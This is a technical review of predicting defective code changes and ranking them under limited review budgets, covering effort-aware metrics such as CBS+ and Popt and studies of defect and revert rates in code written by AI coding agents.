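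The average PR-AUC of eight predictors fell from 0.805 to 0.016 on Linux and from above 0.8 to 0.091 on FFmpeg. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Five standard remedies for unbalanced data, such as duplicating the rare examples, did not solve the problem.

Part of this fall occurs because vulnerable changes are much rarer in the full data. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of vulnerable changes and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In the restricted Linux data, 90% of its warnings would be correct. In the full data, fewer than 4% would be, even though the predictor is no worse at telling vulnerable changes from safe ones. PR-AUC should therefore be compared with the score for random guessing, which is about 0.53 in the restricted data and 0.005 in the full data. On the full Linux data, the average predictor still scored about three times as high as random guessing.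 JIT-Fine, the best existing method in the restricted tests, scored 0.005, the same as guessing.

Another common mistake is to split changes into training and test sets at random, which lets a model learn from changes made after the ones it has to predict. *KG-Commit* compared random splits with a test in date order, using an F1 score averaged over defective and clean changes. Gradient boosting, which combines decision trees one after another, scored 0.720 with random splits and 0.636 in date order. The model that used only added lines scored 0.667 and 0.637, so the clear advantage gradient boosting had with random splits disappeared in date order. Because an easy test can make the wrong model look better, a team choosing a predictor should ask for results from later changes in a realistic mix.

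### Whether models understand the change

A predictor can read code without using what the edit does. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a dataset of 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes from 22 C and C++ projects. To avoid the errors of SZZ, it started from reverts whose messages identified the earlier change, and kept only changes within a single function. GPT-4o then judged each case three times, and a case was kept only if all three answers attributed the revert to a defect. About half of the candidates failed this check, mostly because the message did not give a clear reason for the revert.

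For the clean group, the researchers looked at up to five later changes to the same function and discarded any case where a message mentioned a revert or bug fix. They also required at least one later edit to the function, to exclude abandoned code, and again required three acceptable answers from GPT-4o. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the defective labels by hand and judged 92 correct, five ambiguous and three wrong. They did not check the clean labels by hand.

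Researchers fine-tuned three small code language models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and UniXcoder, with 125 to 220 million parameters) and Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion. They trained the models on each project's earliest changes and tested them on its latest ones, using five input formats. Formats that listed only the edited lines worked better than whole functions, which were often too long to fit in the input.

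CodeBERT had the best result, an F1 score of 0.397, with a precision of 31% and a recall of 56%. Since 23.6% of the changes are defective, flagging every change would give an F1 of 0.38. Only CodeBERT beat that, in two of its five formats, so Nam and colleagues are generous in describing the models as substantially better than random baselines. CodeBERT's ranking is somewhat better than random, with a PR-AUC of 0.335 compared with 0.236 for a random order. The scores are probably low partly because every change stays within one function, so the models get little help from differences in size and spread.

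The researchers then distorted the inputs for CodeBERT and Qwen2.5. If a model uses the meaning of an edit, mixing up the old and new code should make its predictions much worse.

| Distortion | When it was used | CodeBERT F1 | Qwen2.5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the "changed line" markers in random places | Training and testing | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Swap the old and new function in half the cases | Testing only | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
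| Reverse the "added" and "deleted" tags | Testing only | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Swap the added and deleted code in half the cases | Training and testing | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

The largest drop was 0.013, when Qwen2.5 received reversed tags. It was statistically significant but tiny.

The distortions changed the correct answer, so stable scores are a bad sign here, although they are usually a good one. Suppose a developer replaces `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);`, so the program checks that `p` exists before using it. Swapping the old and new code turns this fix into a change that removes the check and can make the program crash. The two changes contain almost the same words, so a model that relies on which words appear will give them nearly the same score.

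This result calls for some caution because the F1 scores were so low to begin with that they had little room to fall. But CodeBERT's PR-AUC, which was well above the level of guessing, also barely changed when the tags were reversed (0.3349 to 0.3345). In two of the tests, the models were also trained on distorted data, so they could have learned to rely on something else. Still, their performance barely fell without the information, which suggests that they had made little use of it. The tests cover only two models, the larger of which is small by current standards, and Nam and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

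A predictor like this can still identify fragile parts of a program, but it helps much less in distinguishing good edits from bad ones to the same part. A team has to make that distinction with the fifty similar billing changes described earlier.

### What the measures mean when an agent is the author

Measures of size mean the same thing for AI-written code as for human-written code, and a longer change still has more places for a mistake. But the relationship between size and risk may be different for agents. If an agent typically writes twice as many lines as a person for the same task, a predictor trained on human changes will give nearly all the agent's changes a higher score. Ranking the agent's changes by score could still be useful, but a fixed threshold would flag too many of them.

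The spread of a change is still easy to count, but one reason for counting it is weaker when an agent writes the code. People find scattered changes hard partly because they have to remember every place that needs editing, while an agent can search the whole codebase in seconds and so might forget fewer places. However, a change that touches many subsystems still has more ways to break something, and it is still hard for a human reviewer to follow. A team would have to estimate from agent-authored changes whether spread should count for less in their risk scores.

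Whether a change fixes a bug is also useful for scoring AI-written code, since a bug fix usually means working on code that has already caused problems. Kamei's method identifies fixes by searching commit messages for certain words. If an agent describes its work differently from the team's developers, the same search will miss some fixes or label other changes as fixes. A team that assigns tasks to agents can avoid this by recording whether each task was a bug fix.

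File history mostly remains useful too. A file that needed five fixes last year warrants caution no matter who edits it next. But the number of developers who have changed a file becomes misleading. If ten people each assign an agent a task, the count is one developer when the agent works under its own account and ten when it works under their names. The time since the last change also shrinks as agents submit more work. In the open-source projects Kamei studied, shorter intervals went with higher risk, so an old model would raise the scores of many files just because work had sped up.

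Measures of author experience are unreliable for AI agents. Kamei and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced programmers were significantly less likely to introduce defects. People learn a codebase by working on it, so the number of changes they have made is a rough measure of what they know. An agent's count also rises with each change, but the agent does not normally learn from those changes unless someone retrains it or gives it notes from past tasks.

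Counting an agent account's earlier changes as experience could lower its risk scores a lot. Suppose a predictor gives the natural logarithm of experience a weight of −0.2. For otherwise identical changes, an agent account with 10,000 earlier changes would then have a quarter of the predicted odds of a defect that a newcomer with 10 would have. The count would also carry over when the model is upgraded, although the new version might make quite different mistakes.

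If the agent works under a developer's name, the measure describes the person who assigned the task. That may still be useful, because someone who understands the code can give better instructions and notice a bad result. But it differs from the measure the predictor was trained on, so it needs its own weight. Ownership, meaning how much of a piece of code a person wrote or maintains, has the same problem. A developer may be the recorded author of a file that an agent wrote and nobody has read closely. Recording who last reviewed the file and who has fixed problems in it would be more informative.

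Dropping the experience measures may not reduce accuracy much. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a system at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, that scores changes without any information about the author. According to its summary of earlier research, size and complexity were the strongest predictors, and experience added a complementary signal. The good results for added lines alone also suggest that a score can work without experience measures.

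A risk score can also use measures of how the program behaves. *TraceJIT* (Morita, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2024) used execution logs to find which lines started or stopped running after a change. In the best cases across two open-source projects, adding this information to traditional measures improved AUC by 5.9% and precision by 44.8%. The measure works the same way for human and AI authors.

### Inputs that only AI authors provide

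A team that uses agents can also take new measurements, because it can record how an agent produced a change and ask the agent to produce the change again. None of the predictors described above uses these measurements, so the ones below are proposals for a team to test.

The most direct replacement for experience is a track record, meaning the past defect rate of a particular agent version on a particular type of task. The difficulty is that each combination may have only a few examples. A standard solution is to start from the overall defect rate and move away from it as evidence accumulates:

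**estimated rate = (defects found + k × overall rate) ÷ (changes + k)**

Here k is the weight given to the overall rate, measured in changes. Suppose the overall rate is 10% and k is 50. An agent with 2 defects in 10 database changes would get an estimate of 12%, though its raw rate is 20%. With 100 defects in 500 changes, the estimate would rise to 19%. Because labels arrive late, the estimate will be least reliable for the newest version of the agent.

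Another possible input is the model's own token probabilities. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Low probabilities for the tokens it wrote might show where it had no clear best continuation. But an average over the whole change can hide a single doubtful choice. If 199 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.984. The lowest few values would be more informative and would also identify particular lines.

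Low probabilities can also be harmless, for example when several variable names would work equally well. A model may assign high probabilities to every token of code that solves the wrong problem, so high probabilities do not rule out a mistake. Some providers do not make these probabilities available, so a team may not be able to use them.

A team can detect a model's uncertainty without access to its internals by giving the agent the same task several times, running the resulting programs on the same inputs and checking whether their outputs agree. Outputs are a better comparison than text because two correct programs can look quite different. In the earlier discount example, three of five programs might use `total > 100` and two `total >= 100`. They would disagree only on orders of exactly $100, so a reviewer would know what to check. The disagreement would also suggest that the instructions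 were unclear.

Five attempts cost about five times as much to generate as one, plus the cost of running them, so a team might reserve this method for changes where an escaped defect would be expensive. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts come from the same model with the same instructions and can all make the same mistake. If the task description gives the threshold as "over $100" when the shop's rule is "$100 or more", all five programs may agree on the wrong rule.

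A team can test any of these inputs by storing it when the agent submits a change, waiting for the labels, and checking whether it improves predictions for later changes. The baseline model should already include the size of the change, because longer changes contain more tokens that could have a low probability and more behaviour that could differ between attempts. A new input might therefore appear to predict defects when it mostly measures length.

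## Measuring a ranking under a fixed review budget

Suppose ten changes are waiting for review and one reviewer has time to read 200 lines. The changes have 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60, 100, 200 and 500 lines, or 1,000 in total. Those with 20, 30, 200 and 500 lines are defective, but nobody knows this yet. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that one organisation's peer reviewers read a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects. At that rate, the budget is about an hour of work.

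The team wants to know how many defects a reviewer will find in an hour by following a predictor's ranking. The usual accuracy measures don't show this, because they don't account for how long each change takes to read.

### What accuracy, F1 and AUC leave out

Suppose one predictor flags only the 20-line and 30-line changes, and another flags only the 200-line and 500-line ones. Both label eight of the ten changes correctly, so both have an accuracy of 80%, and they also share a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67. But a reviewer can check the first predictor's warnings in 15 minutes and needs three and a half hours to check the second's. The reviewer therefore finds eight defects an hour with the first predictor and about 0.6 with the second.

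AUC can even be higher for the ranking that finds fewer defects within the budget. The example has 24 possible pairs of one defective and one clean change, and the defective change is the larger one in 17 of them. Sorting from largest to smallest has an AUC of 0.71, while sorting from smallest to largest has 0.29, which is worse than a random order. A reviewer who starts with the smallest change gets through seven changes in the hour and finds two defects. A reviewer who starts with the largest can't finish the 500-line change within the budget. If they skip it, they spend the whole hour on the 200-line change, which contains one defect.

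On real data, ranking code by predicted defect probability alone can find fewer defective items than a random order within the same budget. *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors* (Guo, Shepperd and Li, 2024) trained 16 kinds of model on 72 data sets of files, classes and changes. With this ranking, the top 20% of lines contained 15% of the defective items on average, while a random order would have found about 20%. This is probably because models give large items high scores, so a few of them use up the budget. *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (Lavazza, Rotoloni and Morasca, 2025) cites a similar finding from 2010, in which some models that looked reasonably good on traditional measures did worse than random selection once effort was taken into account.

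*A Systematic Review of Unsupervised Learning Techniques for Software Defect Prediction* (Li, Shepperd and Guo, 2019) points out that F1 also gives no credit for correctly identifying clean code, although developers benefit from knowing what they can skip. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a team has to pick one.

### Four effort-aware metrics

To calculate an effort-aware metric, researchers simulate a reviewer who reads changes in ranked order until the budget runs out. The budget is usually 20% of all the lines that the changes add or delete. This figure comes from studies in which about 20% of files contained about 80% of the defects, but *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* notes that it has no special significance.

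| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall@20% | Defective changes opened within the budget, divided by all defective changes |
| PCI@20% | Changes opened within the budget, divided by all changes |
| IFA (initial false alarms) | Clean changes opened before the first defective one |
| Popt | How close the whole ranking comes to the best possible order |

Huang, Xia and Lo (2018), in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, proposed PCI (the proportion of changes inspected) because switching between many changes takes time that a line count doesn't measure. They added IFA (the number of initial false alarms) because developers tend to abandon a tool whose first suggestions are all wrong. They cite a survey on fault-locating tools in which most practitioners considered it unacceptable for the first ten suggestions to be false alarms.

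In the example, the budget is exactly 20% of the lines, and the table compares three ways of using it. "Perfect knowledge" means sorting by true defect density (defects per line), which puts the smallest defective changes first.

| | Smallest first | Perfect knowledge | Largest that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes opened | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Lines read | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Defects found | 2 | 2 | 1 |
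| Recall@20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PCI@20% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| IFA | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking changes with perfect knowledge of which are defective finds no more defects than reviewing the smallest changes first. After the two small defective changes, only 150 lines remain in the budget, and the next defective change is 200 lines long. Recall@20% is therefore the same for both orders, even though the perfect-knowledge order finds those two defects with a quarter of the reading. PCI and IFA show part of this difference.

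All these figures assume that a reviewer who opens a defective change always notices the defect. With a catch rate of 68%, the reviewer would find about 1.4 defects on average instead of 2.

Popt uses a curve that shows the share of lines read on the horizontal axis and the share of defective changes found on the vertical axis. A good ranking climbs steeply at the start. If S is the area under a curve, then

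**Popt = 1 − (S_optimal − S_ranking) / (S_optimal − S_worst)**

Sorting by true defect density gives the optimal curve, and reversing that order gives the worst curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, the worst scores 0, and a random one scores about 0.5.

For smallest-first, the curve reaches 25% of the defects after 4.5% of the lines, 50% after 10%, 75% after 50%, and 100% at the end. The area under it is 0.683, compared with 0.826 for the optimal curve and 0.174 for the worst, so Popt is 0.78. Sorting from largest to smallest scores 0.22. Here Popt, unlike AUC, agrees with the number of defects found. But Popt covers the whole curve, so most of the score can depend on the order of changes that nobody will have time to read.

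### When one defect costs more than the others

All four metrics weight every defective change equally. Suppose the defect in the 200-line change would cause ten units of loss and each of the other three would cause one, for a total of 13. Smallest-first review prevents two units, or 15%, and so does a ranking based on perfect knowledge of which changes are defective. Reading only the 200-line change prevents ten units, or 77%. This option looked worst when defects counted equally, but it is the best whenever that defect would cause more than twice as much loss as each of the others.

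Ranking by return per hour of review accounts for the loss, but it can still lead to a poor choice when one change would use up the whole budget. Suppose a 200-line change would use the whole budget and return ten units, while a 20-line change would return one. Both have the same return per line (10/200 and 1/20), but a reviewer who starts with the 20-line change no longer has room for the other. For changes this large, the team has to compare combinations of changes that fit the budget.

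### Sorting without training

Kamei and colleagues trained a model called effort-aware linear regression (EALR) for limited review budgets. It predicts a change's defect density. In the training data, this is 1 divided by the number of modified lines for a defective change, and 0 for a clean one. With a budget of 20% of the modified lines, the model found 35% of the defective changes.

Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, then ranked changes without training a model. They sorted the changes by one measure at a time, lowest value first, using 12 of Kamei's 14 measures. They left out lines added and lines deleted because these define the effort. Sorting by file length, for example, puts changes to short files at the top. The idea came from earlier research in which small modules had more defects per line than large ones.

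Surprisingly, sorting changes by a single measure worked better than EALR on Kamei's six open-source projects. Sorting by file length found 43% of the defective changes (Popt 0.71), sorting by the time since the files last changed found 41% (Popt 0.70), and EALR found 31% (Popt 0.58). A team could use such a sort from the first day of a project or of a new AI agent, and would need labels only to check how well the sort worked.

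Wei Fu and Tim Menzies repeated the experiment in 2017 with Yang's published code and obtained the same figures for these two sorts. When they looked at each project separately, only two to six of the 12 sorts, depending on the project, found significantly more defective changes than the best trained model, and about half found significantly fewer. The best measure also varied by project, so a team without labels could not know which to choose. In the Columba project, sorting by the time since the last change found 57% of the defective changes and sorting by file length found 44%.

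Fu and Menzies therefore built OneWay, which uses labelled past changes to choose one measure and then sorts new changes by it. It found 42% on average, and they concluded that teams need labelled data after all. Their figures support the weaker conclusion that the labels mainly helped avoid choosing a bad measure, since sorting by file length beat EALR in all six projects and did about as well as OneWay on average. Trained models had a much clearer advantage in precision, where a random forest averaged 0.46 and OneWay averaged 0.19.

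Huang and colleagues explained why such a simple sort finds so many defects. Most changes are small and a few are enormous. The largest in Columba modified about 87,000 lines, 13% of the project's total. A sort that puts short files first also tends to put small changes first, so the reviewer gets through many more changes on the same budget. In a typical two-month test period, the reviewer would open 516 changes when sorting by file length and 223 with EALR. Sorting by file length finds 39% more defects, but the reviewer has to open 2.3 times as many changes.

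A reviewer who sorted changes by file length would also open an average of 53 clean changes before the first defective one, and 137 in Mozilla. With EALR, the average was one clean change. Yet the two methods had almost identical F1 scores, 0.218 and 0.227.

### Classify first, then sort

Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches in CBS+ (classify before sorting). A logistic regression first estimates each change's probability of being defective, using all of Kamei's measures except lines added and lines deleted. Changes that score at least 0.5 go on one list and the rest go on another. CBS+ sorts each list by probability divided by size, highest first. The reviewer starts with the first list and moves on to the second only if budget remains.

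Suppose the classifier flags all four defective changes in the example and wrongly flags the 60-line one, giving all five similar probabilities. The reviewer opens the changes with 20, 30 and 60 lines, after which the 200-line one doesn't fit in the remaining budget. The reviewer finds the same two defects as with smallest-first, but opens three changes instead of seven.

The table shows how the methods compared on the six projects, using tests in date order.

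| Ranking | Recall@20% | Changes opened | Precision | IFA | Popt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EALR (trained) | 0.31 | 33% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.57 |
| File length (untrained) | 0.43 | 60% | 0.16 | 53 | 0.71 |
| OneWay (trained) | 0.42 | 52% | 0.19 | 65 | 0.70 |
| Smallest change first (untrained) | 0.66 | 86% | 0.17 | 68 | – |
| CBS+ (trained) | 0.47 | 33% | 0.28 | 1 | 0.65 |

Smallest-first has by far the highest recall, but the reviewer has to open 86% of all changes. Opening 86% of the changes at random would find about 86% of the defective ones, and smallest-first finds fewer, so it is worse than chance at picking them out. Its recall is high because the changes it selects are short, so more of them fit within the review budget.

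EALR found 31% of the defective changes by opening 33% of all changes, and sorting by file length found 43% by opening 60%. Only CBS+ did better than picking changes at random, finding 47% by opening 33%. These figures are averages across projects, so the comparison is approximate, but the differences are large.

Popt is misleading here. It ranks CBS+ below the file-length sort because CBS+ puts every flagged change, including some huge ones that take up the middle of the ranking, ahead of every unflagged one. If the calculation stops at 20% of the lines, CBS+ scores 0.43 and the file-length sort scores 0.33. The score at 20% is the relevant one for a team that will never read most of its code.

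A team can also adjust the 0.5 threshold in CBS+ to suit its reviewers. Lowering it puts more small changes on the first list, so reviewers find more defects but have to open more changes. At a threshold of 0.4, CBS+ found more defects than the file-length sort and still required opening fewer changes. Calculating the share of changes opened doesn't require labels, so a team can choose the threshold before it knows which changes are defective.

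### Later comparisons

Until then, the dispute had relied on the same six projects, whose records end by 2010. Yan, Xia and colleagues, with a co-author from Alibaba, later compared CBS+, OneWay and sorting by file length. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) reports that this study confirmed that CBS+ also worked best in an industrial setting, although the most important measures differed from those in open-source projects. In *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised methods for effort-aware cross-project defect prediction*, Ni, Xia and colleagues (2020) compared trained and untrained methods when the training data came from other projects. They judged the trained methods more promising in practice because testing resources are limited and the effect on developers matters.

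Untrained methods have done better in other comparisons. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that untrained methods classified code as defective or clean about as well as trained ones. But that evidence is shaky, because 11% of the 2,456 results they collected were internally inconsistent (for example, some published scores implied an impossible number of defects) and another 33% came with too little detail to check.

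Guo and colleagues found that smallest-first was still hard to beat on recall. They cite a model that other researchers designed to find the most defects in 20% of the lines, which beat smallest-first on only 14 of 30 data sets. One reason is that dividing a probability by size magnifies small errors in low probabilities. If a model gives a short change a 1% risk when it should be 2%, the change gets half the score it should and may rank below a very long one.

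EA-Z reduces the effect of small differences between low probabilities by replacing each probability p with 0.05 + 0.95p before dividing by size. An increase from 1% to 2% then raises the score by 16% instead of doubling it.

| Ranking | Recall@20% | IFA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 0.629 | 21.2 |
| CBS+ with a random forest | 0.355 | 4.0 |
| EA-Z with a random forest | 0.626 | 10.6 |
| EA-Z with the best-performing model | 0.637 | 13.8 |

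EA-Z matches smallest-first on recall with fewer initial false alarms. But the 0.05 floor makes its ranking more like smallest-first, because size decides much of the order when most probabilities are low. EA-Z may therefore also require reviewers to open many items, but Guo and colleagues did not report how many.

These tests are also easier than real review because they ignore when changes arrive. Bludau and Pretschner argue in *Rethinking Effort Awareness* that this makes effort-aware evaluations overstate performance. Huang's tests ranked two months of changes at once, but a developer can't wait two months to learn whether a change will get a review. The 200-line budget might really be 40 lines a day for five days, and then no change longer than 40 lines would fit into a single day. A team can instead set a cut-off based on recent weeks and review each new change that scores above it,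 though it will run out of time on some days and have time to spare on others.

### Whether lines measure effort

In all these results, a change with twice as many lines counts as twice as much work. Huang and colleagues give an exception, a change that adds the same copyright notice to many files. It may have thousands of lines, but a reviewer can check it quickly.

Lavazza and colleagues call the standard metrics "size-aware" rather than effort-aware. They showed mathematically that a metric's result depends on which measure stands in for effort. They also evaluated the same model twice on real code, measuring effort first by lines of code and then by McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through code and increases with each decision, such as an `if`. The difference between the two evaluations ranged from slight to large.

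In the ten-change example, suppose the 500-line change is mostly repetitive data that a reviewer could check in ten minutes. Someone who knew which changes were defective could then review the 20-, 30- and 500-line changes in 25 minutes and find three defects. A ranking based on line counts would still put the 500-line change last.

Line counts may still be good enough for ranking. *Is lines of code a good measure of effort in effort-aware models?* (Shihab, Kamei and colleagues, 2013) studied four open-source projects that had recorded how much effort each bug took to fix. A combination of complexity, size and past edits predicted this effort better than lines alone, but switching to it made no significant difference to which files the model flagged. Lines alone did underestimate the amount of effort, by about 66% compared with the best predictor. If the same were true of review, work that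 a manager expected to take ten hours would take almost thirty. This evidence is only indirect, though, because fixing a bug is different from reading a change.

Studies of other kinds of effort also suggest that size is a crude measure. *The standard coder* (2019) found that the time developers spent writing a change was only weakly related to its number of lines, and that deleting old lines took hardly any effort compared with writing new ones. If reviewing works the same way, metrics that count a deleted line like an added one overestimate the effort of reviewing a change that mostly deletes code. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) found no relationship between size and time to merge in 845,316 pull requests or in another 401,790 code reviews. This is weak evidence about reading time, because a change that takes five minutes to read can wait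 days for someone to open it. For the same reason, a team can't use merge times to estimate review effort.

Each change probably also takes a fixed amount of review time, regardless of its size. Huang and colleagues asked developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies to compare reviewing 300 lines split across 30 changes with reviewing 300 lines split across 10. Of the 54 who replied, 37 expected the 30 changes to take substantially longer, 11 expected the 10 larger changes to take substantially longer, and six saw little difference. The majority mentioned the time it takes to switch between tasks and look up the code around each edit. Some of the others said that a large change is harder to understand. These are opinions, and nobody timed the reviews.

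Adding a fixed time per change hurts smallest-first ordering the most. Suppose each change in the example takes 12 minutes to open and understand, plus reading time at 200 lines an hour. A reviewer who starts with the smallest then finishes only three changes in the hour and finds one defect. With perfect knowledge of which changes are defective, the reviewer would still find two defects, in 39 minutes.

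A team can estimate its own review time by recording how long reviewers spend on a sample of changes and fitting a formula with a fixed number of minutes per change plus additional minutes per line. Researchers have also tried to predict review effort for agent-authored changes directly.

### Large and numerous changes from agents

The comparisons in this section used code that people wrote, mostly long before coding agents existed. Agents alter the size and number of changes, and these metrics depend on both.

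The first problem is that many teams can no longer review 20% of the lines. If the amount of code triples, as it roughly did per developer at Meta, and review hours stay the same, a budget that used to cover 20% of the lines now covers less than 7%. In the example, this cuts the budget from 200 lines to 65. A reviewer who starts with the smallest changes then opens three and finds one defect, while a reviewer who knew where the defects were would still find two. A team should measure recall at the budget it has, because a method that does well at 20% may do poorly at 7%.

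Any ranking that divides by size pushes large changes down the list. Suppose an agent wrote the three largest changes in the example and people wrote the other seven. Smallest-first would use the entire budget on the human-written changes and leave 800 agent-written lines unread, including two of the four defects. If the agent keeps submitting changes of that size, humans may never review its work. CBS+ doesn't solve this, because it puts large flagged changes at the bottom of its first list.

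If the ranking accounted for the losses a defect would cause, a large change to important code could rise to the top. The metrics also assume that a reviewer reads all of a change or none of it, but a reviewer with 100 lines of budget left could read the riskiest 100 lines of a 500-line change. The team could also reserve some hours each week for large changes.

Splitting code into many small changes causes a different problem. Suppose the agent submits its 500-line change as 25 changes of 20 lines each, one of which contains the defect. A reviewer who starts with the smallest changes would read the 10-line and 15-line changes and eight of the 26 changes of 20 lines before the review budget ran out, and would no longer reach the defective 30-line change. If the reviewer picks at random among changes of equal size, the expected number of defects found falls from 2 to 0.6, even though the code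 is the same.

Splitting the work can also hide a defect. One of the 25 changes might alter what a function returns while another still relies on the old result, and each would look correct by itself. A team that assigns tasks to agents can avoid both problems by grouping all the changes from a task and ranking them as a single item, with their total size and combined risk. The reviewer then opens one item instead of 25 and can check whether its parts work together. The group may be too large for the budget, though, so the team would still need a way to review large items.

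## What is known about defects in AI-written code

Ranking code changes for review saves time only if some changes are much more likely to be defective than others. Most research on AI-written code has instead measured its average defect rate, which teams also need to know, but for different decisions.

The average defect rate helps a team decide how much review agent-authored code needs in total. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes a month and 9% are defective. It then adopts agents and submits 3,000 changes a month, of which 6% are defective. Each change is a third less likely to contain a defect, but the number of defects doubles from 90 to 180 a month.

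How much a predictor can help depends on how those 180 defects are distributed among the 3,000 changes. If every kind of change has the same 6% defect rate, any 600 changes chosen for review will contain about 36 defects. If the 600 changes with the highest risk scores contain 60% of the defects, reviewing those changes instead will cover 108.

### Bugs that developers fixed later

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) made the most direct comparison of agents and people in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They matched 2,275 merged pull requests by five agents (Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin) in popular Python projects with 2,275 pull requests by people from the same projects and periods. They found bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "crash", and used the SZZ algorithm to trace the fixes to the commits that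 probably introduced the bugs.

The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In all four, agent-authored changes introduced bugs less often than human ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021). The researchers call the differences negligible, which may understate them. Splitting the data four ways makes a small difference hard to detect, and combining the four p-values by Stouffer's method gives about 0.004, though this somewhat overstates the certainty because changes to the same project aren't independent. The effect size in the last part, a Cramér's V of 0.068, is also larger than it sounds. If about 20% of all the changes had introduced a bug, it would correspond to roughly 17% for agents and 23% for people.

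The labels are a bigger problem. In an earlier test, this version of SZZ had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. Errors on that scale hide real differences, even if they affect both groups equally. Suppose 10% of human changes and 6% of agent-authored changes are defective, and SZZ flags 67% of the defective changes and 10% of the clean ones. It would then flag 15.7% of human changes and 13.4% of agent-authored changes, so the agent-authored changes would appear 15% less likely to be defective when they are actually 40% less likely.

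Khosravani and Mockus also found some results that favoured the agents. They looked at bug fixes written by people and checked who had made the previous change to the same file. If an agent's work needed fixing as often as anyone else's, an agent with 20% of a project's commits would have made about 20% of those previous changes. Claude Code had made 0.33 times its expected share, which would be 6.6% in this example. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, an open-source coding tool.

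The previous change to a file may have had nothing to do with the bug, so Khosravani and Mockus checked this shortcut against ordinary SZZ in 357 cases. The two methods agreed in 99% of cases on whether an agent or a person was responsible. But SZZ traced the bug to an agent in only about four of the 357 cases, so a method that always named a person would have matched SZZ about as often.

Missing data is another weakness. Between 15% and 46% of recent commits were absent from the database, so the real previous change was often missing too, and the paper calls this measure its weakest evidence on quality. The measure also counts only fixes that people wrote. Developers may well ask Claude Code to fix bugs in its own work, and those fixes would not count.

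### Reverted work

Revert rates differ by agent. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the rates were 0.17% for the agent and 0.90% for humans. Developers reverted OpenHands' commits more often than human ones (1.38% compared with 1.03%), perhaps because they often use it in new projects, where they try things and undo them.

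Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick* that 2.66% of 33,580 agent-authored pull requests contained at least one reverting commit. This rate is per pull request, whereas human revert rates of around 1% are per commit. The pull requests contained 86,315 commits, so if each of the roughly 890 affected pull requests had one reverting commit, about 1.0% of the commits were reverts.

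The paper describes this work as unsuitable after integration. But commits in a pull request are normally made before the merge, so the figure probably includes work that someone undid during review. If so, some of these reverts are signs that review was working.

The share of pull requests that included a revert ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that Copilot's pull requests usually contain many more commits than Codex's, which may explain part of the gap because more commits mean more chances to include a revert.

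### Problems that tools found in the code

Other studies inspect the code instead of waiting for someone to fix it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used static analysis, which checks code without running it, before and after 302,579 commits by five AI assistants. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The researchers counted a problem as new if it appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit had changed.

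| Type of problem | Problems introduced | Commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells (hard-to-maintain code) | 432,748 | 8.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 1.7% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 0.5% |
| All | 484,366 | 9.1% |

Most of these problems are things like unused variables that do no immediate harm, so the 9.1% is not a defect rate. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported problems by hand and found that 86% were real. The assistants removed slightly more code smells from existing code than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

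Liu and colleagues then looked for each problem in the latest version of its project, and 22.7% were still there. The share was about the same for problems less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). This suggests that developers fix most problems early or not at all, although problems also counted as fixed if they disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the file.

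Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human-written code because they saw no reliable way to identify code written without AI. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, did compare the two, and its figure of 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code has circulated widely. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* covers 470 open-source pull requests, 320 written partly by AI and 150 by people alone, and sorts their issues into the company's own categories. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* gives the averages as 10.83 issues per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one.

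In a December 2025 press release, CodeRabbit reported 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in AI-written code as in human-written code. It called these issues defects, although they include formatting and naming problems. It also didn't count issues per line, and if the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long, the number of issues per line would be the same. CodeRabbit's David Loker admitted that it was difficult to double-check who had written the code. The company also benefits from the message that AI-written code needs more checking.

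ITPro also mentions a report by the company Cortex in which pull requests per author rose by 20% and incidents per pull request by about 23%, which together would mean about 48% more incidents per author. The figures cover all code, so it isn't clear from them whether AI-written changes caused the rise. Chen and Stratton, by contrast, found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents.

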